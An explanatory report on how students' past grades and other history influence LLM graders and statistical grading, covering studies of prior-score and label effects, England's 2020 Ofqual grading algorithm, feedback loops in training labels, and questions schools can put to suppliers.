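| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 (−0.05 to 0.00) | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.04) | +4.2 |

Scores fell for seven of the eight models by more than the choice of texts could easily explain, although two of those falls were tiny. The attempt number may have contributed, since it always appeared with the prior score. All the prior scores were low, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high one would have raised the ratings.

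Lowering the rating may have been reasonable. The models had no way to detect that the earlier scores were random, and a genuine earlier score would be some evidence of quality, as in Kelley's formula. But if the models were treating the scores as evidence, a prior score of 1 should lower the rating more than a prior score of 3.9. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average rating fell from 5.00 to about 4.36 whichever of four prior scores it was given. For one summary, however, its rating rose by about 0.27 for each extra point of prior score, so the prior score acted much like a student prior with a fixed weight.

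Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two corrective instructions on that summary. With neither instruction, the metadata lowered GPT-4.1's rating by 0.43. When they told the model to ignore prior scores and attempt numbers, the rating still fell by 0.46, although the size of the prior score no longer mattered. When they asked it to reason step by step through each criterion, the rating fell by 0.63. These results come from one text and one model, so they show only that these instructions can't be relied on.

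The warning did better in a separate test on business messages that people had sorted into three categories. For 219 messages, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the prompt included a wrong earlier label. With the warning, it was 74.4% whether or not the label was there. In another 222 cases that an earlier program had mislabeled, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 when it didn't see the wrong label and 25 when it did. If seeing a wrong grade has the same effect on language models, a student who appeals would be better off with a second grader, human or machine, who hasn't seen the first grade.

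### Marking a class in one conversation

A teacher who pastes one answer after another into the same chat also gives the model a history, because the earlier answers and grades stay in the conversation. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, using graduate students' reports on software engineering research. Grok 4.1 Fast graded 50 reports in three ways: each one separately, all of them in one continuing conversation in alphabetical order of file name, and all of them in another conversation in reverse order. The researchers ran each version three times and averaged the grades.

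Grades from either conversation differed significantly from those the model gave when grading separately. Overall grades did not differ significantly between the two orders, but the students' rankings changed. On a measure where 1 means two sets of grades have the same pattern, the two orders scored 0.53. Separate grading scored 0.37 against alphabetical order and 0.51 against reverse order, while repeated runs of separate grading on the full set of 180 reports scored at least 0.67. So the conversation seems to have changed the grades by more than the model's ordinary inconsistency, though Zhou and colleagues don't report the size of the shift in grade points.

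They also conclude that conversation moved the grades away from human standards, but the evidence for this is thin. They checked what share of the reports that teaching assistants had graded B or below were among the model's lowest 20%. The share was 41.67% for separate grading, 33.33% for alphabetical order and 25% for reverse order. These percentages imply that about 12 of the 50 reports had low grades, and that five, four and three of them were in the model's lowest 20%. A random ranking would put two or three there. With a cut-off of 40%, the number was six for both separate grading and reverse order.

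The earlier material in these conversations came from other students. If a teacher marked one student's whole portfolio in a single chat, the history would be the student's own, and a weak first essay might affect the grade for the second, as it can with human graders. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this. Starting a new conversation for each answer prevents earlier work, whether from other students or the same one, from affecting the grade.

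### Labels and clues about the student

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, came closer to testing the effect of a student's record. They asked four models for feedback on the same 600 essays by eighth graders, with and without an added sentence about the student. One version of the sentence said the student "does not meet academic standards in this class", and another said the student exceeds them.

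With the low-achievement label, the models wrote more about spelling and grammar and used more words such as "should", "unclear" and "proofread". With the high-achievement label, they more often invited the student to "consider" or "strengthen" an argument. The 20 words most typical of feedback for low achievers made up about 11% of the feedback when there was no label, 13% with the low label and 6% with the high one. Some difference between the labels was inevitable, since Tan and colleagues chose words that distinguished them. The comparison with unlabelled feedback is more informative. That feedback was closer to the feedback for low achievers, so the high label changed the models' feedback more than the low label did.

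Two students had written the same essay, but one would hear less about how to improve the argument, although a teacher might want feedback to depend on the student's needs. Tan and colleagues measured only the wording of the feedback, so the study doesn't show whether a label would change a grade. The models they tested often underlie classroom products such as MagicSchool and School AI, according to Education Week (2026), though the study did not include the newest models.

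Other labels do seem to affect scores. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Models*, Warr, Oster and Isaac (2023) gave ChatGPT identical passages of student writing with different descriptions of the student's race, family income and type of school, and reported evidence of racial bias. Outside education, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that adding a famous backer's name to a description of a business model raised a language model's rating by 12 to 13 percentage points. This is evidence that a good reputation can raise a score, which Kapetanovic and colleagues could not show using low prior scores.

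An essay can contain clues to the writer's background even when the grader isn't told it. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o to guess from an essay whether English was the writer's first language and, in a separate session, to score the essay from 1 to 6. When GPT-4o had guessed correctly, its average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers. When it had guessed wrongly or declined to guess, its average error was 0.04 points smaller for non-native speakers.

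This doesn't show that the model recognized non-native speakers and then treated them differently. The guess was not part of the scoring session, and the non-native speakers it identified probably wrote the essays with the most unusual English, which may be harder to score for that reason alone. The guesses were also right less often than always guessing "native" would have been, since they averaged about 82% accuracy and about 90% of the writers were native speakers. Overall agreement with human raters was higher when the guess was correct, with a weighted kappa of 0.633 compared with 0.485.

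Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of style more directly. They wrote answers to 60 questions and rewrote each one three ways, with grammatical errors, in informal language, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers, while trying to keep the content the same. They told two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, to ignore style and score the content from 1 to 10. Informal language still lowered essay scores by 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen, and non-native phrasing lowered them by 1.35 and 0.90.

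In mathematics, the largest average penalty was only 0.40 points. One informal answer, easy to recognize as correct, explained how to subtract 5 from both sides and "then just divide by 2 and boom x = 4". But the models gave nearly all the mathematics answers close to full marks, so the test is weak evidence of how style affects the score for a partly correct explanation. It is also harder to change an essay's style without changing the quality of its argument. If students with weak records tend to write informally, a penalty for informality would also be a proxy for their records.

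### Past marks as examples and training data

Some language model graders use teachers' past marks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes a prompt that contains the question, a few other solutions with their grades, and the new solution. From the graded examples, the model can learn what earns credit on that question, but also how strict the grader was. If Teacher B graded the examples and gave a correct but brief solution a 2, the model may give other brief solutions a 2.

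A developer can also train the language model further on past grades, but this makes it an ordinary scoring model and brings back the problems with labels. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small models on about 3,900 graded answers from their two exams. On the computer vision exam, the models' average error for new students was between 1.75 and 2.01 points out of 35, whereas the two human graders differed by 2.83 points. After training, the harsh preamble had almost no effect on the models' grades.

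The models seem to have learned more than the habits of particular graders, because training on one exam also improved their grading of the other. Training on the computer vision exam alone cut the average error on the machine learning exam from 7.95 points to 5.36, on a scale of about 65. Training on the machine learning exam cut it to 3.54. Some of the remaining difference may come from the graders' standards and some from the questions. The conditions were also unusually good, because each training grade was the average of two people's marks, which dilutes any one grader's severity. A model trained on one teacher's marks would not have that advantage. The models also received no information about the students' earlier results.

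None of these studies measured how a language model's score changes when it is given a student's own past grades. None tested a grader trained on a single teacher's marks, or a commercial product that supplies the grader with a student profile. The experiments on prior scores and labels used older models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, while the studies of newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, examined accuracy, severity and consistency instead.

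A developer could easily run the missing experiment by having a model grade several hundred real answers three times each, with a strong record, a weak record and no record attached. Comparing the first two sets of scores with the third would show whether a strong record raises scores, a weak one lowers them, or both.

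## What reliance on history does to grades in schools

In the summer of 2020, students in England received grades that depended on past results, because the government had cancelled exams during the pandemic and examiners had no answers to mark. Officials chose each use of this history and wrote down the formula, so the method was not a learned shortcut. The case still shows how students are affected when past results almost completely replace answers.

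The dispute was over A-level grades. Most students take A levels at 18, usually in three subjects. The grades run from A* down to E, with U for ungraded, and universities use them to select students.

### Why England didn't simply use teachers' grades

Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, asked schools to judge what grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject's exam, and to rank all their students taking that subject.

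In *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), its interim report on the results, Ofqual explains why it didn't award the teachers' grades unchanged. Those grades would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 64.9%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would perform on a good day. That may be reasonable for any one student, but every year some students have a bad day, so the predictions were too high overall. The education secretary had also told Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades similar to earlier years, partly so that students from other years would not lose out when competing for the same places.

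Ofqual's main argument was about fairness between students in the same year. Some schools had graded more generously than others, and there had been no time to train teachers to a common standard. A student at a cautious school would have lost out to an equally good student at a generous one.

High marks can come from a lenient marker or a strong class. Ofqual dealt with this ambiguity by assuming that a school's results would resemble its past results, after adjusting for any change in the students. It kept the teachers' rankings because earlier research had found correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 between teachers' estimates and actual grades, although only about half of the estimates were exactly right.

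### From a school's past to a student's grade

Ofqual's interim report works through an example of a school with 35 students taking a subject in 2020. These are the steps for the proportion who would get a B or better:

1. Over the previous three years, 38 of the school's 89 students in the subject had got a B or better, which is 42.7%.
2. A national table shows how students with different GCSE results (from exams taken at 16) went on to do at A level. It predicts 38.3% for the school's earlier students and 43.7% for its current ones, so the current group looks stronger by 5.4 percentage points.
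3. The exam boards could find GCSE results for only 89% of the current students, so they counted 89% of the difference. The school's predicted share is 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%.
4. That is 16.6 students out of 35, which rounds to 17. The same calculation for grade A gives eight, so the students ranked 9th to 17th get a B.
5. Each student then gets a notional mark that depends on how close they are to the next grade. The exam boards could move the grade boundaries to bring the national results for the subject into line, which changed the grades of students near a boundary first.

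In general, the formula for the share of students at grade *k* or above in school *j* is

Pₖⱼ = cₖⱼ + rⱼ(qₖⱼ − pₖⱼ),

where c is the school's past share, p and q are the shares that the national table predicts for its past and current students, and r is the proportion with known GCSE results, taken from whichever group has the lower proportion. Ofqual's binding rules for the exam boards, *Requirements for the Calculation of Results in Summer 2020*, specify three years of past results for most A levels but only one or two for GCSEs, which had recently changed.

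A student's own GCSE results counted only through their effect on the group. The teachers' proposed grades entered the formula only through the ranking. In the example, 96.9% of the 35 students should pass, which is 33.9 students and rounds to 34. The student ranked last therefore gets a U in the fourth step, even if the teachers had proposed a comfortable pass.

### The exception for small groups

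A school that has entered six students in three years has very few past grades on which to base a distribution. Ofqual therefore gave more weight to teachers' grades for small groups. It measured group size by the harmonic mean of the current and past entries, an average that stays low if either number is low. Students received their teachers' grades if this mean was below 5 and the formula's grades if it was above 15. Between those values, the weight shifted gradually from the teachers' grades to the formula's.

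Suppose a school has 8 students this year and had 24 over the previous three years. The harmonic mean of 8 and 24 is 12, so the teachers' grades get a weight of (15 − 12)/(15 − 5), or 30%, and the formula gets 70%.

Letting teachers' grades stand in small groups was statistically sensible, for the same reason as the weighting in Kelley's formula. But the teachers' grades were generous on average, so students in small groups tended to do better. In music, 69% of schools had groups this small, and the share of grades at A or above rose by 16.5 percentage points from 2019. In mathematics, 9% of schools did, and the share rose by 0.8 points.

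Ofqual expected small groups of students to receive more generous grades. It could have lowered grades in larger groups to keep the national total steady, but it decided that those students shouldn't be penalised. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools and by 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual compared this difference with the ordinary variation between types of school, but group size probably explains part of it, since colleges tend to have larger classes.

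### How accurate the predictions were

Ofqual tested the method by using earlier years to predict the known 2019 results. The method predicted 68% of A level history grades exactly, 61% in mathematics, 50% in French and 27% in Italian. In 51 of 55 subjects, more than 90% of the predictions were within one grade at schools with at least ten students in the subject. Ofqual called this broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary marking, measured by how often an examiner's marks lead to the same grade as a senior examiner's.

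Ofqual had no teacher rankings for the 2019 students, so it ranked them by their actual exam marks. This made the test easier than the real task in 2020, because the order of the students already came from their exam answers and historical data determined only the number at each grade. Even so, about a third of the grades in history and half of those in French were wrong. Teachers' rankings would presumably have led to more errors. However, the figures for French and Italian include many small groups, for which the real procedure relied more on teachers.

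Predicting a result to within one grade is also easier than it sounds. In 2019, 17.5% of A level grades were As, 25.9% were Bs and 24.4% were Cs. A method that gave everyone a B would have been within one grade for 68% of those A level results.

When an examiner makes a mistake, another examiner can reread the script and correct it, but students whose grades came from their school's past results had no script to re-mark. Ofqual did arrange exams in the autumn.

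### Whose grades fell

The calculation lowered 39.1% of the A level grades teachers had proposed, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most reductions were by one grade, and Ofqual pointed out that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teachers'. The teachers' grades were too high overall, so a lowered grade wasn't necessarily wrong.

*Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021), a study for Ofqual and two other government bodies, found that 68% of students received at least one grade below what their teachers had proposed. For 10.3% of students, the reductions added up to three grades or more. Of the entries for which teachers had proposed an E, the lowest pass, 28% received a U.

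The method had particular difficulty with an exceptional student at an ordinary school. Suppose a school has had no A*s in a subject for three years. It enters 30 students whose GCSE results match those of earlier groups, except that one student from the top tenth nationally replaces one from the fifth tenth. In Ofqual's example table, students in the top tenth have a 36.1% chance of an A*, and those in the fifth tenth have a 0.5% chance. The change adds 35.6/30, or about 1.2 percentage points, to the school's predicted share of A*s. The top-ranked student would get an A* only if that share reached half of one thirtieth, or about 1.7%. The student therefore gets an A at most, unless the national adjustment moves the boundary far enough.

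Improving schools had a similar problem. Suppose 40%, 50% and 60% of a school's students got a B or better in three successive years, with no change in the number of students or their GCSE results. The formula would predict 50% for the fourth year, ten percentage points below the latest result.

Ofqual considered allowing for trends in schools' results but decided against it because few schools improve steadily. In an analysis of GCSE results, only 0.8% of schools had improved by more than the national change in both 2015 and 2016, while 8.5% had gone up and then down or the reverse. Projecting trends would therefore have introduced new errors, and projecting only the upward ones would have raised grades nationally. This is a good argument if the aim is accuracy on average, but the decision did not help students at the few schools that really had improved.

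### The reversal and later evaluations

Students received the calculated grades on 13 August 2020. Four days later, after a public outcry, Ofqual told the exam boards to give each student the higher of the calculated grade and the teachers' grade. This reversed the reductions but brought back the differences in generosity between schools that the method was designed to remove.

Noden and colleagues examined whether some groups of students were more likely to lose three or more grades in total. After allowing for school and subject choice, they found no evidence of a link with family background, special educational needs or the language spoken at home. The differences they found were small. At a typical school, the predicted chance was 15.7% for white female students, 14.5% for white male students, 17.0% for Asian female students and 15.6% for Asian male students. An earlier Ofqual analysis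 also concluded that the grades didn't widen existing gaps between groups.

This is useful evidence against one common fear, but it doesn't answer the objection about individuals. A method can treat every demographic group alike and still give the wrong grade to the best student in a weak school. The formula also acted on whole schools, so an analysis that controls for school removes much of its effect. Noden and colleagues acknowledge that, because the exams never took place, nobody can know whether the teachers' grade or the calculated one was closer to what a student would have achieved.

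### Why good quality figures can mislead

A grading method that copies past distributions will produce stable distributions whether or not the right students get the grades. Yet Ofqual offered the stability of the results as evidence that its method had worked. For example, the share of students with exactly three As differed from the previous year's by only 0.1 percentage points.

A scoring model has answers to read, which Ofqual did not. If it also gives weight to history, however, its quality figures can improve for similar reasons. Take reliability, which testers often estimate by comparing a student's scores on two similar questions. Suppose these scores correlate at 0.6 across students. Now assign each student a fixed random number, with the same spread as the scores but no connection to what the student knows, and let it make up 40% of both scores. The correlation becomes

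(0.6² × 0.6 + 0.4²) / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.72.

The scores are more reliable because the random number is the same both times. A real record contains more information than a random number, but some of the reliability it adds also comes from the record being the same both times. Meanwhile, the score has become less sensitive to the answer, so an answer that is one point better now raises it by only 0.6.

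Using history can also raise a model's agreement with teachers without giving it any more information about what a student wrote. On ASSISTments, adding the teacher's past average to a model that used only the answer made it much better at predicting grades.

An average can also hide large errors for a few students. Suppose using history reduces the grading error by 0.1 of a point for 95 students whose work is about the same as usual, and increases it by 0.88 for five who have suddenly improved. The average error falls by about 0.05, so a developer who looked only at the average would call the model better.

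### A student who improves

The figure of 0.88 comes from a simple case. Sam's past scores average 1.8 out of 4. Sam has now understood the topic and writes answers worth 4. If history has a weight of 40%, the model's score is

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1.8 = 3.12.

As with Daniel, what happens next depends on whether teachers' grades or the model's own scores go into the record. If the 1.8 is an average of ten answers and every new answer is worth 4, the model's scores raise the average more slowly than teachers' grades would, because each score is partly based on the old record.

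| New answers already in the record | Next score if teachers' grades enter the record | Next score if the model's scores enter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| 10 | 3.56 | 3.42 |
| 30 | 3.78 | 3.61 |
| 90 | 3.91 | 3.78 |

These numbers follow from the assumed formula and are not observations of real students.

The scores can also become training labels for the next version of the model. Suppose the first version weights the answer at 60% and the student's record at 40%, and the developer trains a second version on its scores. With the same inputs, the second version can learn the same weights and match its labels perfectly. An accuracy test on such labels would show no errors, although Sam would still get a 3.12.

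In this model, the weight on history stays at 40% if teachers accept every suggested score. If they instead replace one score in five, chosen at random, with a grade based only on the answer, the weight on history in the new labels falls to 32% (0.8 × 40%), and to about 26% after a second round. The weight grows only if a later system mixes in the record a second time, which would cut the weight on the answer from 60% to 36%.

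### Whether teachers check suggested grades

The effect on grades therefore depends largely on whether teachers correct the suggested scores. The number of scores they accept is a poor guide to how often they check the suggestions. When a teacher on ASSISTments gives the suggested score, the data don't show whether the teacher read the answer and agreed or clicked without reading.

A platform could test whether the model's suggestions influence teachers by hiding them for a random sample of answers. If teachers' grades are much closer to the model's when they can see its suggestions, the suggestions are influencing them. That influence might still be helpful, for example if a suggestion makes a teacher notice something they would have missed. A stricter test would, with the teachers' consent, make some suggestions a point too high or too low and count how many the teachers leave unchanged.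 The platform should also check whether teachers correct history-based scores for students like Sam, since a teacher who remembers Sam's earlier work may find a 3 plausible.

In England in 2020, teachers could not correct the calculated grades before students received them. Schools' past results may also have influenced the grades teachers proposed. In May, Ofqual announced how many years of past results it would use, partly to help schools that wanted to take a "data-led approach" to their own grades. If a school adjusted its proposed grades to fit its past results, they would have matched the formula's grades more closely without either set being more accurate.

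### Where schools use these tools and what rules apply

Teachers in the United States can get suggested scores from ASSISTments, and classroom products such as MagicSchool and School AI let any teacher use general language models to help with marking. The scores from these tools are usually suggestions, and the teacher remains responsible for the grade. Rules for exams therefore may not cover homework, even though homework can count towards a final grade.

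American schools now have less federal guidance on AI bias. On 3 December 2026, the US Education Department announced that it was withdrawing 118 guidance documents, which it called "outdated, inconsistent, or unnecessary", and said it wanted to curb federal micromanagement (Modan, 2026, *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*). They include a Biden administration document on AI bias, according to Klein (2026), in *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*.

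Civil rights law still applies without the withdrawn guidance, but the Education Department has also changed how it enforces that law. In July it decided that a school policy that disproportionately harms one group of students counts as discrimination only if it is intentionally discriminatory (ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026)). A scoring model that marks down students with weak records could harm some groups disproportionately without anyone intending it. The department is now unlikely to act on such a case, so most of the checking falls to states, districts and schools.

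The European Union's AI Act classes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, which brings duties on matters such as documentation, data quality and human oversight. The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Schools should confirm the date in force before they rely on a supplier's legal duties.

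In England, Ofqual said in 2024 that exam boards could not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. This protects students taking regulated qualifications such as GCSEs and A levels, but it doesn't govern how a teacher marks an ordinary class essay. It also wouldn't by itself stop history from affecting a grade, because a human marker may accept an AI-suggested score that is partly based on history.

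### What a school should ask a supplier

A school can't see how a commercial model was built, but it can ask for evidence before buying. An overall accuracy figure isn't enough. The supplier should be able to provide:

- A complete list of what the model receives besides the answer and the task. This should cover past grades, earlier drafts and their scores, names, class or teacher identifiers, and anything the software adds to a language model's prompt.
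- The source of the grades used in training, including how many teachers gave them, whether those teachers knew the students, and whether any of the grades began as the model's own suggestions.
- Accuracy within individual classes, and for teachers and students who were absent from the training data.
- The scores that identical answers receive when the supplier attaches a strong record, a weak record and no record.
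- The average error, with its direction, for students whose latest work is much better or worse than their past work.
- Evidence on how teachers respond to wrong suggestions, rather than a count of the suggestions they accept.
- A separate score for the answer alone, stored unadjusted, so that a teacher can explain the grade and a student can appeal against it.

If the supplier can't provide the comparison with different records, a school can run a small version itself. It could create two test accounts, build a good record in one and a poor record in the other, and submit the same 20 answers from both, several times each. A consistent gap between the two accounts' scores would show that the software uses the record.
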